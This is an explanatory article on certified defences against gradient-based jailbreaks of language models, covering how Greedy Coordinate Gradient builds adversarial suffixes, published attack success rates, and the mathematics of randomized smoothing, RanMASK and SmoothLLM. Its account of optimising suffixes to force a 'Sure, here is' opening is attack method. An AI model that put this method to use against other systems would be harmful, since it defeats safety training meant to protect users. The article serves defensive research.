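# Certified defences against gradient-based jailbreaks through input perturbation and denoising

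## Gradient-based jailbreaks and what a certificate promises

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In a gradient-based jailbreak, a search algorithm attaches a string of text to the request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model complies. One family of defences makes many copies of the prompt, randomly changes or hides parts of each, often repairs the copies ("denoising"), and takes a vote over the results. Some of these defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the prompt below a stated size can alter the outcome. The technique took shape in image classification in 2019, and researchers began applying it to jailbreaks in 2023.

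Language models read text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, follows one sentence through a model. Each token becomes a number, and each number corresponds to a vector called an embedding. The model uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

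A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, including harmful instructions, so developers train it further to decline certain requests. Refusals and compliant answers usually differ in their opening words. For language models that fill in an answer over several passes instead of from left to right, *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) lists "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" as typical opening words for compliance, and "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" for refusal.

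*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) includes a drawing of an attack on a health-advice chatbot. A user asks for help committing tax fraud, and the chatbot apologises and declines. The user sends the same sentence again with a short run of symbols after it, and the chatbot begins, "Sure. Here is a five point plan". The symbols are placeholders, but real adversarial suffixes are similar jumbles of punctuation and word fragments with no evident meaning.

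### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that made such suffixes easy to produce. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, on the assumption that a model which has started to comply will continue. The target includes the restatement because, with "Sure" alone, the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

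Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^\star$ for the target opening. The search tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two strings. A low loss means that the model is likely to open its answer with $y^\star$. With an image one could now nudge each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Tokens come whole, so GCG uses the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each token) only as a hint about which swaps look promising. The hint is a linear estimate and often wrong. The algorithm therefore runs the model on a sample of the suggested swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and starts over. The request itself stays as the user wrote it.

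Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial systems whose internals the attackers could not see. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked.

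Those numbers date from 2023, and even then they were less reliable than they look. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful requests, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. On newer models, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured 62.6% for a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for one with a billion and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Model size may explain the decline, as they conclude, but the three models also come from three developers with different safety training. The search was also much smaller than in the 2023 experiments, with 200 rounds of 100 candidate swaps instead of 500 rounds of 512, which is under a tenth of the work.

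Opinion of gradient-based attacks was accordingly low by late 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, called current ones "still unreliable" and generally recommended other attacks. Then the search algorithms improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with a library of more than 30 earlier methods repeatedly wrote and tested new attack algorithms. One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The best earlier method got 47.5% of 40 unseen harmful requests past it, and the best new one got 80%. This result is directly relevant to certificates because most of them protect this kind of safety detector, which labels a prompt before any model answers it.

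The term "gradient-based" is also used loosely now. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a Llama-3-8B model protected by a filter for odd-looking text. Their attack succeeded 88.0% of the time using trial swaps alone, but only 42.7% when it also used gradient hints. This difference doesn't matter for a certificate, because a proof about a set of prompts holds for any prompt in that set, however the attacker found it.

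### Attackers, failed attacks and proofs

Experimental results, on the other hand, depend heavily on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs; some get back the probabilities of the possible outputs, others only the finished text. GCG needs white-box access to at least one model, but the suffixes it finds can then be used against black-box models. An adaptive attacker, who may have any of these levels of access, knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Most published defences have been tested only against non-adaptive attackers, and Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them with adaptive attacks.

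Chen and colleagues frame the evaluation of defences as bounding worst-case robustness, the share of requests for which no successful attack exists. Even when a defence withstands every attack its designers try, their search may have missed a successful prompt, so failed attacks give only an upper bound. A certificate provides a lower bound.

The gap between the bounds can be wide. Chen and colleagues ran their strongest attack on 50 AdvBench requests against three models. With deterministic defences, between 0% and 2% of the answers remained refusals. With defences that randomly altered the prompt, 62% to 88% did. They do not believe the higher figures. A 20-token suffix can hold plain English, such as an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, and a detector could reasonably pass a request that ends that way. They argue that the randomness makes dangerous prompts harder to find but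 does not eliminate them.

More searching cannot close the gap either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20. A certificate has to dispose of all of them by argument. Let $g$ be the defended decision rule, $x$ the original prompt and $D$ a count of edits. The true radius at $x$ is

$$R(x) = \max\{d : g(x') = g(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le d\}$$

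and nobody can compute it directly for a large model. A proof supplies a certified radius $r$ that is never larger than $R(x)$. An attack that succeeds with $a$ edits shows that $R(x)$ is smaller than $a$. So $r \le R(x) < a$, and the two kinds of evidence work on the same number from opposite sides. Most of the proofs exploit the noise itself: if randomly damaged copies of a prompt agree by a wide enough margin, a few edits cannot overturn the vote.

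Zou and colleagues doubted this approach in 2023. They observed that developers in computer vision almost never used the best defences of this kind, because they were slow, made the system worse on ordinary inputs, and usually worked only against a narrowly defined class of attacks.

### Which changes the proof covers

The class is narrower or wider depending on the threat set, which is the collection of altered prompts that the proof covers. Three threat sets recur in this literature, and a radius in one does not convert into a radius in another.

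In the standard case, the attacker may replace up to $r$ tokens anywhere in the prompt, both in the request and around it, without changing the prompt's length. The edit count, or $\ell_0$ distance, is the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length differ. Certified radii for these substitutions are small. For a detector built on GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues certified an average of 2.02 substitutions on AdvBench.

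The setting closest to GCG leaves the request intact and lets the attacker append up to $d$ tokens. A 20-token GCG suffix is within this bound when $d$ is at least 20, but far exceeds a radius of two substitutions. Counting substitutions also requires prompts of equal length, and a suffix makes the prompt longer. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* fixes the length by padding the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix becomes replacing the padding. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) lets the attacker choose where to place the optimised string, and a proof about suffixes does not cover a string at the front of the prompt.

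Insertions and deletions form the third set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers the insertion half, with foreign tokens either in one block anywhere in the prompt or scattered through it. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters tokens. In both cases every token of the original request survives in its original order, so the set excludes attacks that delete or reword part of the request. Insertions also show why the radii for different sets do not convert into one another. If an attacker adds one token at the front of a prompt and drops the last one to keep the length, every position may now hold a different token, so one insertion can equal as many substitutions as the prompt has tokens.

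### What the proof holds fixed

A certificate must also specify what provably does not change. People want to guarantee the safety of the full answer, but most certificates cover a detector's label instead. Certifying the model's first word is an intermediate option.

Votes are hard to count when a model's answers are sequences, because two perturbed copies of a prompt will rarely produce the same paragraph. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by using a classifier to label each finished answer harmful or harmless, and certifying the label. Their proof requires a bound on the classifier's error rate.

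Emde and colleagues bound the probability of returning a given answer, without adding noise or voting. A general model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and a second model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted subject, scores $y$ without seeing the prompt. The system returns $y$ only if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, where $N$ is the length of the answer and $k$ sets the tolerance. Otherwise it draws again, and it abstains if none of $T$ draws passes. A single draw proposes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and the rule rejects $y$ if that exceeds $2^{kN} G(y)$, so the chance of returning $y$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ per draw and $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$ over all draws. This bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt of any length. However, it applies to one answer at a time, and summing it over all forbidden answers is intractable, so Emde and colleagues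 check a finite sample of them. The method also depends on the permitted subject being narrow, because a $G$ trained broadly enough for a general assistant would probably score many harmful answers as likely.

The first word is easier, since it is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, and GCG's success suggests that it matters, but it is a poor measure of harm. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns tampering with training data, points out that changing one token shifts the probabilities of all later ones, but that a first word can change from "You" to "To" without affecting whether the answer is harmful. When Tan and colleagues attacked their smallest model, 93.3% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful, so at least three in ten answers contained no refusal phrase and were not judged harmful.

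A detector's label avoids most of this. It has two values, so votes are easy to count, and it comes before any answer exists, so the system can block a prompt labelled "harmful" without answering it. The guarantee can also be one-sided. Kumar and colleagues certify that a harmful prompt stays labelled harmful, but not that a harmless prompt stays labelled harmless, since hardly anyone would work to make an innocent question look dangerous. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to set the threshold for "unsafe" well below half of the vote, which enlarges the certified radius. However, a certificate preserves a label whether or not the label is right, so it doesn't help if the detector misses the plain request.

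### Conditional guarantees

Some published guarantees assume more than that the attack belongs to a threat set. For example, the defence in *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in copies of the prompt and votes on the model's responses. The proof assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Under that assumption, the paper calculates the probability that the defence succeeds. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption, requiring only that the damaged attack become unlikely to work. It explains that such an assumption is plausible for GCG suffixes, which depend on a precise run of characters, but not for jailbreaks that persuade by their meaning.

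*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences of this type, calls these guarantees conditional. It uses the same word for erase-and-check, in which Kumar and colleagues delete tokens from a prompt and run a detector on each shortened version. This obscures a useful distinction. Erase-and-check in its suffix form requires that the attacker added at most $d$ tokens at the end, which is a fact about the prompt alone. The assumption in *SMOOTHLLM* is about how the target model reacts to damaged versions of the prompt, and counting edits can't show whether it holds. It is better to call a certificate unconditional when it holds for every prompt in its threat set, and to keep "conditional guarantee" for a proof that also assumes some property of the attack, such as fragility.

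To get past an unconditional certificate, an attacker has to leave the threat set, with more edits or edits of another kind, whereas a conditional guarantee may fail against a suffix of the same length that survives the noise. An adaptive attacker can search for such a suffix. The audit notes that the assumptions behind conditional guarantees can at least be tested by increasing the damage step by step and checking whether the attack's success falls. But such a test covers only the attacks someone tried, so the premise of a conditional guarantee rests on the same kind of evidence that certificates were meant to replace.

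## Randomized smoothing in image and text classification, 2019 to 2022

Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by voting over noisy copies of it, began in image classification as a defence against attackers who change pixels slightly so that a classifier mislabels a picture. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for it, using tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved the bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The text defences borrowed much of their procedure.

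### Gaussian noise

Let $f$ be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x+\varepsilon) = c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The winning label has probability $p_A$ on noisy copies of the unattacked image. The attacker changes the image by a distance $d$, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At $d = 1$, the attacker can turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 pixels by about 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

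The noise is much larger than the attack, so most noisy copies of the attacked image could almost as easily have come from the original. The proof has to find how few votes the winning label can be left with. Nothing is known about $f$ except $p_A$, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst $f$ that fits. Such a classifier would give the winning label to exactly those noisy images that the attack makes relatively rarer. For Gaussian noise, how much rarer an image becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with the winning label on the side the attack moves away from. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

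The problem now has one dimension. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and measure distance in units of $\sigma$. The winning side has probability $p_A$, so the boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ units from the original image. The attack moves the centre of the noise $d/\sigma$ units towards it, which leaves the winning label with a probability of at least

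$$p_{\text{adv}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

The label keeps its majority as long as $p_{\text{adv}} > 1/2$, which is the same as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 leaves at least $\Phi(0.28)$, or 61% of the vote. An attack of length 0.75 could leave as little as $\Phi(-0.22)$, or 41%, so the proof no longer applies.

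"Best possible" means only that no larger radius follows from $p_A$ alone. A particular classifier may be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose predictions no attack of any size can change, but whose certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. The same search for a worst classifier applies to other kinds of noise, and Delattre and colleagues use a general form of it for changes to text and images together.

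More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ labelled 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it could certify a radius of 3, but only for 12% of images, and its clean accuracy fell to 44%.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that label. They need a fresh sample because the winning label in the first one may be ahead partly by luck, and reusing those copies would bias the estimate of $p_A$ upward.

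The raw share of votes won't do as $p_A$, since it could be too high by chance. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a safe lower bound, written $\underline{p_A}$. Suppose $m$ of $n$ copies receive the label, and the defender accepts a probability $\alpha$ of error. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a result of $m$ or more votes would have had probability exactly $\alpha$. If the true value were any lower, a count this high would have been a rarer accident still. When the vote is unanimous the calculation is easy, because $n$ votes out of $n$ have probability $p^n$:

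$$\underline{p_A}^{\,n} = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, a hundred unanimous votes establish only that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. A hundred thousand raise the bound to 0.99993.

The certificate uses $\underline{p_A}$ in place of $p_A$ in the radius formula, so it holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, here 99.9%. For a given image, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that a misleading sample made the radius too large. This uncertainty comes only from estimating $p_A$. If the bound on $p_A$ is correct, the proof covers every attack within the radius.

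Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies no more than about $3.8\sigma$, which is 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The paper's main results table lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 for a classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$, but that radius exceeds the limit. The appendix correctly lists the figure under $\sigma = 1$, so the corresponding clean accuracy is 44%, not 57%.

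The certificate applies to $g$, which is defined by exact probabilities, but a deployed classifier only estimates them by voting over a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the two leading labels are too close to separate. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may still be able to push the vote close to a tie and force abstentions. A safety detector would therefore need a rule for whether an abstention blocks the prompt. Voting is much faster than certifying, with a prediction from 100 copies taking 0.15 seconds per image and a certificate taking 110 seconds.

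### Hiding tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a defender cannot add Gaussian noise to them. Noise can be added to their embeddings, but an edit to a single token may move its embedding a long way. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a method that suits text better, although it was developed for images. The attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. The defence keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels, replaces all others with a "null" symbol and classifies the result. The proof depends only on counts of positions, so it also applies to a prompt of $L$ tokens.

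Suppose the attacker edits $r$ tokens. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the visible positions, and $\binom{L-r}{k}$ of them avoid every edited position. The probability that a copy contains no edited token is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{L-r}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}}$$

A copy of this kind is identical whether it came from the original prompt or the attacked one, so the base model must treat it identically. Now divide the votes for the correct label on the original prompt into two groups. Votes from copies that hide all the edits survive the attack. Votes from copies that reveal at least one edit may all be lost, but they make up at most $1-\rho$ of the total. After the attack the correct label still has at least $p_A - (1-\rho)$, and it wins if

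$$p_A - (1-\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In practice, $\underline{p_A}$ again replaces $p_A$. For a 40-token text with 4 tokens visible and $p_A = 0.9$, four edits give $\rho = 0.64$ and leave class $A$ with at least 54% of the vote. Five edits give $\rho = 0.57$ and guarantee only 47%, which is less than a majority, so the certified radius is four edits.

Long attacks are hard to certify against because $\rho$ shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of edited tokens $r$. In a long prompt, each edited token is masked almost independently, with a probability equal to the masked share $\beta = 1 - k/L$, so $\rho \approx \beta^r$. (This is exact if the defender masks every token independently with probability $\beta$.) Even a classifier that is right on every masked copy needs $\beta^r > 1/2$, so the share of tokens it sees must be below $1 - 2^{-1/r}$. A classifier that is right on 90% of masked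 copies needs $\beta^r > 0.6$, so it must see a smaller share.

| Edits to certify | Largest visible share, perfect classifier | Largest visible share, $p_A = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 2.5% |

A typical GCG suffix is twenty tokens long. To certify a 200-token prompt against that many substitutions, a perfect classifier would have to recognise a harmful request from six visible tokens. In a longer prompt, the share of tokens that can stay visible is the same, so more tokens are visible. This helps if the prompt repeats itself, but if the extra length is harmless padding, the visible tokens will mostly be padding.

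Images contain a lot of redundant information. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels and still classified 96.7% of the digits correctly. The median certified radius was 8 pixels, while a perfect classifier keeping the same share would have reached 11. Keeping more pixels raised accuracy but reduced the radius. With 100 pixels visible, accuracy was 98.8% and the median radius was 4. On ImageNet they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. The classifier was right on 61% of the images, compared with 76% for an unprotected one, and the median radius among those it classified correctly was 33. The maximum possible radius at that share is 34, so the vote on a typical correctly labelled image was nearly unanimous, and a better classifier could hardly have increased its radius.

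The certified bounds were also well below what an actual attack needed. A black-box attack on the MNIST classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels before the classifier erred or abstained, which is within a factor of four of the certified bound.

Levine and Feizi replaced the missing pixels with a null symbol, and the median radius was 8 on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A concurrent scheme by Lee and colleagues used random values instead, and the median radius was 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. With random values, a classifier cannot distinguish the real pixels from the replacements. Levine and Feizi calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that an ablated image carries more than twice as much information about the original as one with a similar share of pixels replaced at random. Tokens in a prompt can likewise be replaced with a visible mask symbol or with random tokens, and the same argument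 favours the mask, provided the model has learned to interpret it.

### A denoiser before the classifier

Most classifiers have not learned to read noise of any kind. A standard image classifier has only seen clean pictures, so it does badly on noisy copies, $p_A$ is low and the certified radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi, solved this by training the classifier on noisy inputs. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, wanted to protect classifiers that they could not retrain, including commercial ones available only through an online service. They put a denoiser $D$ in front of the fixed classifier, so that the vote becomes

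$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(D(x+\varepsilon)) = c)$$

The proof still holds with a denoiser added, because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as the new base. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows the base to be random, which would cover a denoiser whose output varies slightly each time. If the denoiser works badly, the predictions on noisy copies agree less often and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid.

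Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's changes, but stronger attacks broke them. Salman and colleagues gave their denoiser the much easier task of removing Gaussian noise that the defender had added and whose distribution was known. They trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to make the classifier return the label it had given the clean image. The second kind allowed more images to be certified on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. When they could not obtain a service's gradients, they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers, and it also worked with the service's own classifier.

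On ImageNet, the smoothed version of a standard classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% when the classifier was a black box. A classifier trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%. These results are for denoisers from 2020, and Salman and colleagues expected better denoisers to improve them.

The ablation proof limits denoisers for masked text in two ways. First, the denoiser may take only the masked copy as input. If it also received the full prompt, edited tokens could influence copies in which they are masked, and those copies would no longer be identical before and after the attack. Second, a denoiser can raise $p_A$ but cannot change $\rho$. The shares in the middle column of the table hold for any denoiser because they already assume that every copy gets the right label.

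### SAFER: random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) was the first text defence of this kind to work on a large language model of its day, but it covers a narrower set of attacks. It assumes that an attacker may replace every word of a text, but only with synonyms from a table the defender knows. The defence makes copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its "perturbation set", a group of up to 100 related words, and takes the majority label.

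The proof compares these sets. If a word and its synonym have the same perturbation set, swapping one for the other doesn't change the distribution of noisy copies at all. If the sets overlap only partly, some copies of the attacked text could not have come from the original. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, between the $i$-th word and any of its synonyms. Multiplying the overlaps over all words that the attacker may change gives a number that does the work of $\rho$, and for two labels the condition takes a familiar form:

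$$p_A - \Big(1 - \prod_i q_i\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The product of the overlaps would normally be tiny for a long film review, but it stays large here because of how Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets. They link words through chains of synonyms, and when a linked group has fewer than 100 members, every word in it receives the whole group as its perturbation set. All overlaps within the group are then exactly 1, so the attacker's swaps within it do not weaken the certificate.

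On IMDB film reviews, with BERT as the base model, certified accuracy was 87.35% when every word could be substituted. An unprotected BERT labelled 91% of the reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under a known synonym attack. Accuracy also depended on the size of the substitution sets. With a smaller base model, limiting each set to 20 words gave a clean accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. A limit of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, while at 1,000 both fell below 68% because the random substitutions changed the meaning. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, at 24.9%, though the best earlier method reached only 14%.

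None of these certificates covers a jailbreak suffix, however high the certified accuracy is, because the suffix contains no synonyms of words in the request and so lies outside the threat set. To handle words outside the synonym table, Ye and colleagues suggested adding an "unknown word" symbol to every word's synonyms, but left the details to later work.

### RanMASK: random masks

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, a defence that does not need the synonym table. It applies Levine and Feizi's ablation to words instead of pixels, so an attacker may replace a word with anything, including a misspelling. The method suits BERT and its relatives because these models learn language by filling in masked words. The base model, a BERT relative called RoBERTa, is trained further on masked texts.

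On AG News, a dataset of short news items sorted by topic, RanMASK reached 91.1% accuracy with 90% of the words masked, and the reported median radius was five words. On SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the reported median radius was two words at masking rates of 70% and 80%. Accuracy at those rates was 83.3% and 81.4%, compared with 92.4% at low rates. RanMASK also did better than the alternatives against actual attacks. On AG News, TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded on 83.2% of attempts against an unprotected model and 39.6% against RanMASK. The best results against attacks on SST-2 came from a variant that is more likely to mask words to which a language model assigns low probability. The certificate does not cover that variant because it holds only if every word is equally likely to be masked.

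Zeng and colleagues also present a tighter bound than Levine and Feizi's. The original proof assumes that every copy revealing an edit had voted for the correct label before the attack. In fact only a fraction $\gamma$ of those copies did ($\beta$ in their notation), so the loss is at most $\gamma(1-\rho)$ and the condition becomes

$$\underline{p_A} - \gamma(1-\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The theorem is correct, but $\gamma$ depends on which words the attacker edits, and a certificate has to hold for the worst choice. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ by averaging over randomly chosen positions. They find that the average is almost identical to $p_A$ and from then on set $\gamma$ to the observed share of votes. On the 40-word text above, with 4 words visible and $p_A = 0.9$, this raises the certified radius from four words to five.

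The close match between the average and $p_A$ is no evidence for the substitution, because it would occur with any classifier. Every masked copy shows the same number of words, so every copy is equally likely to reveal a randomly placed edit, and looking only at the copies that reveal one leaves the average vote unchanged. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. The most attractive words to edit are those that indicate the label, and the classifier labels copies showing those words correctly more often than average, so $\gamma$ is larger than $p_A$ for the edits an attacker is most likely to make.

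RanMASK's rule fails in a small example. Suppose 30% of the words stay visible and the sentiment of a review depends on the word "love". The classifier answers "positive" on every copy that shows the word and on 70% of those that hide it, so $p_A = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$. RanMASK's rule computes $0.79 - 0.79 \times 0.3 = 0.55$ and certifies the review against one edit. If an attacker replaces "love" with a misspelling that the classifier reads as negative, the classifier answers "positive" only on 70% of the copies that hide the word. That is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ of the total, so the label flips. The true $\gamma$ for this edit is 1, not 0.79. Levine and Feizi's rule gives 0.49 and correctly does not certify the review.

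The informal argument for the tighter bound is that adversarial texts are fragile, so a copy that shows only some of the attacker's words will often be classified correctly. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to document-ranking systems, relies on the same observation and describes a subset of the malicious words as usually insufficient to deceive the model. That may well be true of existing attacks, but a guarantee that relied on it would hold only for attacks that are fragile in this way.

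A second problem is that at least one of the published radii cannot satisfy the condition. On SST-2 the reported median is one word even when only 20% of the words are masked. At that rate a single edit is visible in about 80% of the copies, $\rho$ is about 0.2, and with $\gamma$ set to the vote share the left side of the condition cannot exceed roughly 0.2. The likely cause is that the pseudocode raises the number of edits until the condition fails and then returns that number, which is one more than the last that passed. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the medians are one too high, and should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2 even under the looser rule. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence that uses the same estimate of $\gamma$, reports a median of one word at a masking rate of 10%, which is impossible for the same reason.

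Masking itself still gives a valid certificate with $\gamma = 1$ and the count corrected, and a later retest is consistent with the formula. *CERT-ED* (2024) applied RanMASK to news articles averaging 385 words and found typical radii of 2, 4 and 7 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. A perfect classifier could reach 3, 6 and 13 at those rates. Accuracy at 95% masking was still 90.1%, compared with 94.2% for an unprotected model.

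Masking 90% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels. Zeng and colleagues explain that many words in a news item indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two words, which heavy masking usually hides. A short harmful request is probably more like an SST-2 sentence than a news item, because replacing one noun can make it harmless. Later work on language models therefore trains the detector on prompts with most of their tokens missing, but no training can recover a decisive word if the remaining words give no hint of it.

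## SmoothLLM and its conditional guarantee, 2023 to 2025

Hiding enough words to certify against several edits can make a short request unreadable. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues released in October 2023, uses much lighter noise. It changed 5% to 20% of a prompt's characters in most of their experiments, so a language model can usually still follow the request. But noise this light rules out the counting proof used for masked text, which needs more than half of the copies to be free of the attacker's edits. Robey and colleagues relied instead on the observation that GCG suffixes tend to stop working when a few of their characters change.

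### From noisy copies to one answer

SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. It makes $n$ copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20, and perturbs each one independently at a noise rate $q$. Insert noise chooses $q$ per cent of the characters at random and adds a random character after each. Swap noise chooses characters the same way but replaces them with random ones. Patch noise replaces a single consecutive run of the same length. New characters come from an alphabet of 100 printable symbols. The noise affects the request as well as any suffix, because the defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it starts.

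The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers at random. Otherwise, including in a tie, it returns one of the answers not judged to be a jailbreak.

For GCG, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any answer without one counted as a jailbreak. The vote is therefore in effect on whether to refuse. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions also count as jailbreaks, but this does no harm because the vote then selects one of those answers. For other attacks, Robey and colleagues used GPT-4 or Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge.

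The phrase list fails when the noise is heavy. At $q = 20\%$, the opening of a request to develop a website for cheating on exams became "Dev:|Bp n websiteVthVt". Llama 2 replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The reply was harmless but contained no listed phrase, so the judge recorded a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues use this to explain why more noise sometimes raised the measured attack success rate with only a few copies.

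Answering perturbed prompts also makes answers to ordinary prompts worse, and a variant of SmoothLLM was meant to avoid this. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if all $n$ perturbed copies jailbreak the model, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. As described, this rule would undo the defence, because when the noise breaks an adversarial suffix, the copies look safe and the model then receives the original prompt with the suffix intact. However, GCG's published success rates against the variant are between 0% and 2%, so the experiments presumably used a different rule.

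### Results against the attacks of 2023

The main targets were Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With swap noise and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%, and Robey and colleagues' adaptive version of GCG was no more successful against this defence.

The SmoothLLM paper also tested suffixes found on Vicuna against commercial models. The suffixes worked on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, 24.9% to PaLM 2, 5.6% to GPT-4 and under 2% to Claude 1 and Claude 2. With SmoothLLM, all five rates were below 1%. These are best-case results, since the chart shows each model's best result from 30 combinations of $q$ and $n$, chosen using the same attacks. The rates for Claude were also so low without the defence that there was little room to reduce them.

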